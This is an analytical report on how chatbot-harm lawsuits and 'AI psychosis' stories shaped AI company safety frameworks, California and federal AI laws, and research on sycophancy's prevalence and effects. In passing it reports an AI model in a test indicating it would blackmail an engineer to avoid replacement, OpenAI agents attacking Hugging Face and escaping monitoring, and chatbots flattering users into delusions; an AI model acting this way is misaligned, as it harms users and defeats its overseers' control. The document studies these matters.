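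OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The company now tracked only capabilities that could cause "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The risk also had to be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not qualify. It said it had set a high bar so that the worst risks would get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". In effect, OpenAI was trying to keep lesser risks from crowding out the worst ones, and it adopted this policy four months before the Raines sued.

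OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. Most of these measures address propaganda and would do little about a chatbot that persuades one user of something false by agreeing with him for weeks. OpenAI said it was still studying its models' effects on emotional well-being, but outside the framework.

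Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage rules. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi, who writes mostly about catastrophic risk, was nonetheless "definitely not okay with" the removal of persuasion, the category closest to the later lawsuits.

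On 22 September 2025, four weeks after the Raines sued OpenAI, Google DeepMind announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A critical capability level is a threshold at which a model may need extra safeguards. This one covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm "at severe scale".

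The chatbot cases probably did not prompt this addition, although the dates suggest a link, because its definition concerns people who deliberately use AI to manipulate others. The lawsuits do not allege that anyone other than the company used the chatbot against the victim. Flynn and colleagues also say that the addition builds on the company's earlier research into manipulation.

Google DeepMind's later experiments confirm this focus. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reported nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers tested whether AI models could manipulate participants' choices about matters such as investments and dietary supplements when told to, and how often the models tried manipulative tactics with and without such instructions. The models were least effective on health topics, and success in one field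 did not predict success in another.

Google DeepMind also tested Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation, but the model did badly in Nicholls and colleagues' experiment with a delusional user. A model can be poor at changing people's minds on command and still agree far too readily with what they already believe, so a company that relied only on manipulation tests could easily miss this second problem.

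In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower tier to its framework for harm that is "significant" but not severe. This tier might have covered the injuries in the lawsuits, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (frontierrisk), an analysis by a researcher at the think tank GovAI, shows that the company created lower-tier levels only for weapons of mass destruction and for models that might evade human control. Manipulation remained in the upper tier as a misuse risk.

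### The Head of Preparedness

OpenAI appeared to bring the two kinds of harm together when Altman announced an opening for a Head of Preparedness on 27 December 2025. He wrote that the effect of models on mental health was "something we saw a preview of in 2025", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’*. By using the word "preview", he presented the mental health cases as an early sign of something larger. He then mentioned models that could find critical flaws in computer security.

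The job was narrower than the announcement suggested. OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* listing put the new head in charge of the framework for capabilities that create "new risks of severe harm". Another OpenAI listing, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, describes the team's concern as threats that could reach "an extreme level of severity". The injuries in the lawsuits fall well below the framework's threshold unless thousands of them are counted together, and nobody has shown that chatbots have caused harm on that scale.

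OpenAI also had a vacancy to fill, because the team's previous leader had moved to run recruiting and it had no permanent head (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, mentions the wrongful death suits as background. The suits may well explain why Altman put mental health in his announcement, but they are a weaker explanation for the job itself.

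### Money, staff and computing power

The leading AI companies do not appear to publish separate budgets, staff numbers or computing use for addressing everyday and catastrophic harms, so nobody can compare their spending on the two from public data.

The few available figures measure different things. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its October 2025 update, but helping could mean writing ideal answers, rating replies or giving general advice, and OpenAI doesn't say how many hours they worked. OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* listing refers to "a small, high-impact team" without giving its size. The salary of $555,000 plus equity is better evidence of the market for senior AI staff than of the team's budget.

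In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligence. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the research team, that OpenAI had never provided it. The company disbanded the team that month, and Jan Leike, who had co-led it, complained on leaving that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Garcia did not file her suit until October, so the chatbot lawsuits cannot be why OpenAI did not provide the computing power.

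Competition also seems to better explain why the companies later retreated from promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the index's reviewers found that all three, along with Meta, had weakened or dropped commitments to stop development if their models approached dangerous thresholds.

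Anthropic changed its commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world might become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on. Families have mostly sued other companies, so chatbot lawsuits are an unlikely reason for the decision.

The index is only a rough guide to effort. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly using public documents. Four of the companies did not answer the institute's survey. Several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. A poor grade for existential safety, the weakest category across the industry, may mean that a company spends little on the problem or that nobody knows how to solve it.

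### After the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI acted faster, and disrupted more of its own work, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind.

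The pauses began months before California sued, so no lawsuit was needed to prompt them. The attack was not the only cause either. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the attack, might have reached the framework's "critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

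OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Automated detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (the small unit of text a model produces at each step) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. If an AI investigator raises a top-priority alert and staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity.

The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Constantin (2026) overstated this as "a fifth of the machine" in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If monitored work made up 30% of OpenAI's computing, for example, the monitoring would add about 6% to the total. The figure is therefore not comparable with the abandoned pledge, although both are 20%.

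The attack also showed that a company can include a danger in its framework and still fail to monitor for it. OpenAI had tracked cybersecurity risks since 2023, but it was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

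Several things could explain why OpenAI moved so much faster than it had with GPT-4o. Nobody disputed whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Pausing a training run delays future products, but removing GPT-4o immediately angered paying customers. OpenAI's framework also required it to stop developing a model with critical cyber capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company appears to have had no published threshold for withdrawing a chatbot that fed users' delusions.

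OpenAI continued its consumer work during the emergency, launching ChatGPT for Teens on the same day that it described the training pauses. Its *Safety* news page for October and early November 2026 lists the new protections for teenagers among posts on detecting misaligned models, a cybersecurity agent and a system for stopping AI workloads. These are only announcements, though, and a company can announce a small project as prominently as a large one.

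## Which AI laws followed the stories

Companies seldom have to explain why they changed a product, but legislators usually have to argue for a law in public. Their reasons are unusually easy to check in California, where legislative staff write an analysis of each bill and CalMatters publishes transcripts of hearings. In autumn 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom also decided on both kinds of AI bill within about two weeks. He signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk from frontier models, on 29 September, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). On 13 October he signed SB 243, on companion chatbots, and vetoed AB 1064, a stricter chatbot bill.

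The chatbot stories could have pushed SB 53 aside or helped it through. The records suggest that they had little to do with it.

### Two bills and two kinds of evidence

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), a staff analysis for a July 2025 hearing, relies heavily on individual cases. Besides Sewell Setzer's death, it describes a 17-year-old in Texas whose chatbot allegedly wrote that it was sometimes not surprised when children killed their parents, and a Belgian father who killed himself after a chatbot reportedly encouraged him to "join" it. Trade groups wanted the bill to exclude general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Staff disagreed, citing sycophancy and people who had become strongly attached to ChatGPT, so the stories helped justify the bill's broad coverage.

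Megan Garcia testified at that hearing. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Assemblymember Gail Pellerin called her story "very powerful" and asked to become a coauthor of the bill. Josh Lowenthal, who was chairing, told Garcia "your advocacy works" and asked to join too. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) lists both among the sponsors. But the bill was not failing before she testified that day, since the Senate had already passed it by 28 votes to 5.

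The day after the Raines sued OpenAI, the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, cited the deaths of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer in a letter urging colleagues to support it (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, 2025). The stories made the bill hard to oppose, and only one Assembly member voted against the final version. But between July and October, the bill lost two of its strongest provisions: independent audits, and a ban on rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, which can encourage compulsive use.

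SB 53 had a different origin. Newsom vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047, in September 2024, a month before Garcia sued. He then set up an expert group, whose recommendations became the basis of the new bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) relies mostly on experiments and expert warnings. In one classroom exercise, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens in an hour. In an Anthropic test, a model that expected its developers to replace it indicated that it would blackmail an engineer.

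Both analyses cite the same 2023 paper on sycophancy, but the staff who analysed SB 53 worried that people attached to flattering chatbots would be easy targets for political propaganda.

The chatbot cases came up briefly at SB 53's hearing on 11 September 2025, sixteen days after the Raines sued. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, mentioned a recent letter from Attorney General Rob Bonta to a large AI developer (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Billen probably meant the letter in which Bonta told OpenAI that he had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers (Fortune, 2025).

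Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, named weapons and attacks on banks and the power grid when asked for the worst scenario. He then mentioned models that "try to get kids to commit suicide", which he said "may or may not" fall within the bill's definitions. One teenager's suicide almost certainly falls outside them, because SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

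Both bills passed easily, though the child-safety bill, SB 243, had somewhat more support. It passed 59–1 in the Assembly and 33–3 in the Senate, while the frontier AI bill, SB 53, passed 59–7 and 29–8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) listed SB 53 again when it announced a package of child-protection laws on 13 October. That may have helped to sell the law to the public, but Newsom had signed it two weeks earlier.

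SB 53's high threshold also excludes some events that alarm the catastrophic-risk community. Companies must report "critical safety incidents", but most categories require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might not have qualified. One category covers models that deceive their developer to evade monitoring, so whether the attack counted would depend on what OpenAI's agents did.

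### From AB 1064 to Adam's Law

The Raines were among the advocates for AB 1064, according to ArcaMax, but the bill did not become law in 2025. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour. According to Tech Policy Press, this included encouraging self-harm and engaging in sexual exchanges. The standard was demanding because even the safest models sometimes respond badly in tests with simulated users. A cautious company might therefore have had to exclude children altogether.

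Newsom gave much the same reason for his veto. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by the technology industry. Both explanations may be partly right, since lobbying is most effective when lobbyists have a plausible argument.

Newsom promised to work on another bill, and in 2026 the legislature passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. One of its authors, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in April that what happened to him "is not an edge case; it is a warning" (Office of Assemblymember Wicks, 2026). Her words echo the Raines' complaint. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September, along with 12 others on children's online safety, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

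The stories also changed what legislators wrote into law. In August 2025, Dean Ball found no mention of sycophancy in several of the main AI laws and bills. Less than a year later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) described a draft that defined "excessively sycophantic" replies as those that validate what a user wants in order to keep the user engaged, to an extent likely to impair the user's autonomy. The final law makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against excessive praise or flattery, according to *A Victory for Children* from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

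| | SB 53 | SB 243 | SB 1119 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 13 October 2025 | 10 September 2026 |
| Main concern | Catastrophes caused by frontier models | Suicide and self-harm among chatbot users | Self-harm, sexual content and manipulation involving children |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents | Keep a protocol for suicidal users, and remind minors to take breaks | Assess risks before release, limit children's use by default, and alert parents to serious danger |
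| Independent audits | Dropped before passage | Dropped before passage | Required |
| Enforcement | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Families can sue over some violations |

California requires independent audits of children's chatbots but not of frontier models. This lends some support to Anthony Aguirre's idea that child-safety laws could create a market for AI testers, but the market will be slow to develop. Under the July draft, audits would start 180 days after the attorney general issued regulations, which could be as late as mid-2028. Illinois legislators had also voted for audits of frontier labs before auditors had gained experience on chatbots.

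The three laws also lend some support to Miles Brundage's worry about a patchwork. A company such as OpenAI will have to send figures on suicidal users to the Office of Suicide Prevention and reports of catastrophic incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general will oversee a third system, for incidents involving children. An incident that began with a troubled teenager and ended in a cyberattack could fall under all three systems.

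Encode, one of the groups behind the frontier law, supported the chatbot law (SB 1119) and asked for it to be stronger, so at least that group did not treat the two laws as competing.

### What OpenAI supported, and when

Leicht predicted that companies would support narrow child-safety rules to relieve the pressure for broader ones. OpenAI's record fits part of that prediction.

OpenAI and other technology companies lobbied against AB 1064 in 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then proposed rival California ballot measures, which they combined on 9 January 2026 into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The combined measure would have required age checks and parental controls, and banned advertising targeted at children (Common Sense Media, 2026).

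Several people involved in the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition later said they had not known OpenAI was funding it. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which summarises a San Francisco Standard report, calls the funding secret. That is slightly too strong, because OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a state filing the company signed on 8 January, names the coalition as "sponsored by OpenAI". But few charities would think to search campaign-finance records before joining a children's coalition, and OpenAI could easily have told them.

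In a March letter, child-safety and civil-society organisations asked OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, argued that the protections were too narrow and that the measure would limit families' ability to sue. Another critic told LAist that changing the measure later would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature, which could lock in weak rules. OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the effort, but legislators used its framework as a starting point for SB 1119.

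OpenAI then supported SB 1119. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, Ann O'Leary, the company's head of global policy, presented the decision as a continuation of its earlier work on teenagers (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that the bill combined strong protections with access to learning tools, and that California could set a standard while Congress had not acted. She also backed independent audits and risk assessments before release. These are real obligations, so the law is more than a token reform.

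O'Leary also welcomed the legislators' decision to preserve "responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory feature". The July draft would have required children's conversations to be deleted within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to keep them. The Raines had listed memory among the features that encouraged their son's dependence. O'Leary argued that it helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns, which could also be true.

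On 28 August, three days before the final vote, legislators narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reported that Altman had tried to speak to Newsom that week, though a person familiar with the matter denied that they spoke directly. Nobody has shown that OpenAI brought about the change. OpenAI (2026) published a letter of support dated the same day as the amendments. The company may have been waiting for those amendments in particular, or just for the final text.

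This is good evidence that OpenAI preferred weaker child-safety rules to stronger ones, but much weaker evidence that it used child safety to avoid rules on catastrophic risk. SB 53 became law in the same session that OpenAI lobbied against AB 1064. Anthropic supported SB 53, while most large developers took no public position at its final committee hearing. Leicht's prediction about what happens after a narrow law passes will take longer to test, because Newsom signed Adam's Law only in September 2026.

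### Other states and Washington

Frontier bills were already rare before the Raine suit. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI-related bills in the 2025 sessions. A dozen, in nine states, were "AI safety" bills of the kind Wiener had proposed, compared with 320 on deepfakes. Chatbot bills therefore had few frontier bills to displace, and if any everyday harm was taking up legislators' time, it was deepfakes. One of the dozen, SB 53, became law, so the number of bills is also a poor guide to results.

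Federal officials first responded to the chatbot cases with measures about children. The Federal Trade Commission began investigating seven companies in September 2025, and senators from both parties introduced the GUARD Act the following month. Transformer treated both as signs of how powerful child safety had become in AI policy, but neither measure dealt with catastrophic risk.

In late 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. According to an opinion article in Deseret News (2026), a Utah newspaper, the order contained a promise to spare child-safety rules, and the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, had made the same promise. Such an exception would give states a reason to present AI laws as child protection.

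Utah's HB 286, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), covered both child protection and frontier safety. It would have required the largest developers to publish a public safety plan, a child protection plan, and summaries of their risk assessments. The sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, had consulted both AI experts and child-safety groups, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. KUER (2026) described a teenager's suicidal conversation with ChatGPT before explaining the bill's requirements on "catastrophic risks". PYMNTS reported that a committee approved the bill unanimously.

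On 12 February 2026 the White House sent Utah legislators a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's "AI Agenda". The bill later failed.

The memo did not explain what was wrong with the bill, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials had not offered any changes that would make it acceptable. It also noted that Sacks had criticised California's frontier law, which HB 286 resembled. In early March, when the bill already seemed dead, Deseret News reported that Utah legislators were still advancing other AI protections for children. The White House was therefore probably objecting to the frontier rules. The child protection plan did not save those rules, and because it was in the same bill, it failed too.

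Whether the White House broke a promise depends on what counts as a child-safety law. Its officials could argue that the exception was never meant for a bill mainly about frontier developers. Campaigners who want to combine child safety and frontier AI in one bill will probably face the same argument.

### Controls prompted by cyberattacks

The administration accepted some government control of frontier models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) judged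 that these measures amounted to licensing in practice, although the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

Officials were mainly worried about what the models could do in cyberattacks. They acted before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and apparently didn't need sympathy for injured chatbot users to do so. Only four months earlier, the White House had opposed a Utah bill that mostly required companies to publish plans. A desire to keep control of AI policy in Washington explains both decisions better than a general dislike of rules for frontier AI.

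The federal controls are also much harder to study than California's laws. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Anyone can read what Garcia told legislators about SB 243, but people outside the federal process can't check which risks led officials to restrict a model.

### A ban and a delay in Europe

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, banned "nudification" apps, which create fake naked images of real people. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December, the European Commission announced. The amendment also postponed the Act's broader duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

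In the Act, "high-risk" mostly refers to AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, so the amendment is not a clear example of a popular ban crowding out rules on catastrophic risk. The EU acted quickly on one vivid present harm and delayed protection against several less visible ones, which gives people focused on present harms more reason to complain than people worried about extinction. Both changes were in one amendment, but that does not show that the ban caused the delay.

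### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and will take control in January. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. They talked about lost jobs, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The stories had evidently made chatbots a subject worth mentioning to voters, but when a candidate raised all three issues, it is hard to tell which one mattered.

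*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, a Transformer analysis, found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In 2025, technology companies and executives had begun announcing campaign groups to fight state and federal oversight. Groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favour AI safety did well. The industry groups' results suggest that money could not easily make voters friendlier to the industry, though a strong year for Democrats would also have hurt any group that had backed Republicans.

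Transformer wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The new Congress could write a law on children's chatbots, on frontier models or on both, and the election results did not show clearly which option voters preferred. Any such law would normally need President Trump's signature.

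## Whether the stories match the size of the harm

Legislators and voters reacted to these stories without a reliable count of the people chatbots had injured. A single death can justify a safer design, but anyone deciding how much money or staff time to spend on the problem also needs to know how common it is.

### What OpenAI counted

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations. The company estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. These groups overlap.

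OpenAI did not say in the post how many users it had. Earlier that month, Altman had put the figure at 800 million a week, which would mean 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gives a figure of 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the percentages had stayed the same, that would mean 630,000 and 1.35 million people.

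These are counts of people in apparent distress, and they could be just as high if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone. People tell a chatbot about troubles they already have, and a good reply may help them. Some of the people OpenAI counted are probably not ill, since false alarms can outnumber real cases when a condition is rare. The company may also have missed some people, such as a user who calmly discusses a delusion as if it were a scientific discovery.

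It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is high. In 2023, 1.4% of American adults reported in a federal survey that they had made a suicide plan in the previous year. If ChatGPT's users made plans at the same rate, and each planner mentioned the plan in about five and a half weeks of the year, 0.15% of users would show signs of planning in an average week. Both assumptions are guesses, so the calculation shows only that OpenAI's figure could reflect an ordinary rate of suicidal planning.

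### Illness that would have happened anyway

*International incidence of psychotic disorders* (Jongsma et al., 2019) pooled studies from many countries and found 26.6 new cases a year per 100,000 people. At that rate, more than 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would develop a psychotic disorder each year even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Many of them would be talking to ChatGPT as they became ill. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, which would mean roughly 70,000 deaths a year among 800 million users.

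A few dozen lawsuits therefore can't show whether chatbots have raised the number of suicides. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide risk by only 1%, it would cause about 700 deaths a year, too few to notice in national statistics.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander surveyed readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to estimate how common "AI psychosis" is (*In Search Of AI Psychosis*). He asked them to take part without telling them the subject, and 4,156 did. They reported 77 cases among themselves, their families, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. Alexander assumed that this covered 150 people per reader, or 623,400 in all, which gives about one case per 8,000 people. He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 a year.

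Alexander could classify 60 of the cases. In 19, the person already had a psychotic illness, and another 19 involved a clear risk factor, such as drug use. Sixteen people had taken up odd ideas but otherwise lived fairly normally. Only six had apparently developed full psychosis with no known risk factor, so he put the rate for such cases at about 1 in 100,000 a year.

To check the method, he also asked readers how many people close to them were identical twins or were called Michael, and the answers came close to the true rates. But readers may not know that a friend is delusional, or what the friend was like before, as reliably as they know the friend's name. The stricter estimate also rests on six second-hand descriptions. If it is roughly right, it amounts to about 3,400 Americans a year, compared with some 90,000 who would develop a psychotic disorder anyway.

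### What clinicians wrote down

Medical records avoid some of these problems because clinicians have examined the patients. A Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" (Aarhus University, *New research*). The team found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their condition worse. For 11 of them, the apparent harm involved delusions. The team also found 32 patients who seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

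Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, called the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" because the search could find only what staff had happened to write down. He also thought part of the rise in such notes over time came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots.

Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched a larger set of records after clinicians there noticed more patients with delusions involving AI. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), they classified 28 of 215,712 mental health patients, or 0.013%, as having AI psychosis. Of the 28, 61% were having their first psychotic episode. In 64% of cases, the chatbot had apparently worsened existing symptoms, and it rarely seemed to have started them.

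Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers linked this timing to the model's sycophancy. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems because the later period was longer, so an even spread would have put about 16 of the cases in it. ChatGPT also gained hundreds of millions of users in those months, and news stories gave clinicians a reason to ask about it.

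The researchers' preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes two further groups. Seventeen patients with psychosis had used AI with no clear effect on their illness. Another 28 had delusions about AI, but their records contained no sign that they had used a chatbot, so a delusion about ChatGPT is poor evidence that ChatGPT caused it.

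### Old delusions about new machines

That finding supports the philosophers Nielsen and Osler (2026), who argue in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that people have always built delusions from whatever their culture offers, including its machines. In 1810 a London doctor described a patient, James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was controlling him. On this view, chatbots are only the latest subject of old delusions of persecution, grandeur or romance.

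Nielsen and Osler also object that the term "AI psychosis" covers too much. People use it for worsening schizophrenia, but also for believing that a chatbot is conscious or falling in love with one, which a person can do without losing touch with reality. The label could lead clinicians to treat different illnesses as one, and could make users too ashamed to ask for help. Nielsen and Osler's list of cases commonly called AI psychosis includes those of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, whose families' lawsuits are mainly about suicide.

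They also object to "AI-induced psychosis". They argue that if chatbots could make healthy people psychotic, clinics should be seeing many more cases, because so many people now use chatbots. This argument would count against a large effect but not a small one, because a few thousand extra cases a year would go unnoticed among the usual ones.

They still find the term useful because it draws attention to companies that design chatbots to be agreeable, and they think it may be one of the few ways to hold those companies to account while regulation is weak. This fairly describes what the stories have done, but a term that is useful to campaigners can still mislead people about how often the harm occurs.

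### Experiments on agreement

Records can't show what would have happened to the same patients without a chatbot. Researchers can answer a narrower version of that question by randomly assigning people to different chatbots.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from GPT-5.1.

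Suppose someone thinks the rule is 60% likely to be "even numbers rising by two" and 40% likely to be "any even numbers". An agreeable chatbot offers 8-10-12. If that sequence is ten times as likely under the narrower rule, the odds for that rule rise from 3:2 to 30:2, and the person's confidence in it rises from 60% to 94%. But the chatbot picked the sequence to fit the guess, so it is no evidence about the real rule. Batista and Griffiths proved that even a perfectly logical person who doesn't realise this tends to become surer of the first guess without getting closer to the truth.

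Their results for four of the five groups were:

| How GPT-5.1 chose the sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. The puzzle took about five minutes and nobody cared much about the answer, so the result is evidence of how false confidence can grow, not of psychosis. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which restricting a sycophantic chatbot to true statements makes delusional spirals less common but does not eliminate them.

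*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested more personal topics in two studies with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person.

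Conlon and Schwardmann found that discussing a decision with a chatbot moved people away from their first leanings, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from 30 on subjects such as investing and sharing money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. People moved away from their leanings even though the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. A more sycophantic version weakened the effect but still did not make people more extreme than those who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

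The two experiments are compatible, because the chatbot controlled all the new evidence in the number puzzle, while in the decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied, even a flattering chatbot mentioned considerations that people had overlooked. Most ordinary requests for advice are probably more like those decisions. A person who has stopped talking to friends and spends all night with a chatbot is in a situation closer to the number puzzle. Neither experiment included people at risk of psychosis or conversations lasting weeks.

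### Which came first

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed about 391,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had gone through delusional spirals. In a related analysis, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users did so in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the conversations much better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. But the logs came only from people who had gone through such spirals, so we can't tell from them how often similar conversations end harmlessly.

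Illness may also lead people to use chatbots more. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed 952 people, 267 of whom had an elevated risk of psychosis. The higher-risk group was significantly more likely to use generative AI very heavily and to treat it as a friend, therapist or partner, though no more likely to have tried it. The psychiatrist Karthik Sarma calls this a "chicken and egg" problem in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

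In individual cases, the chatbot's role can be hard to separate from other causes. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot encouraged her, but she had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and either can contribute to psychosis. In another case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians treated the chatbot as one of several factors and not the main cause.

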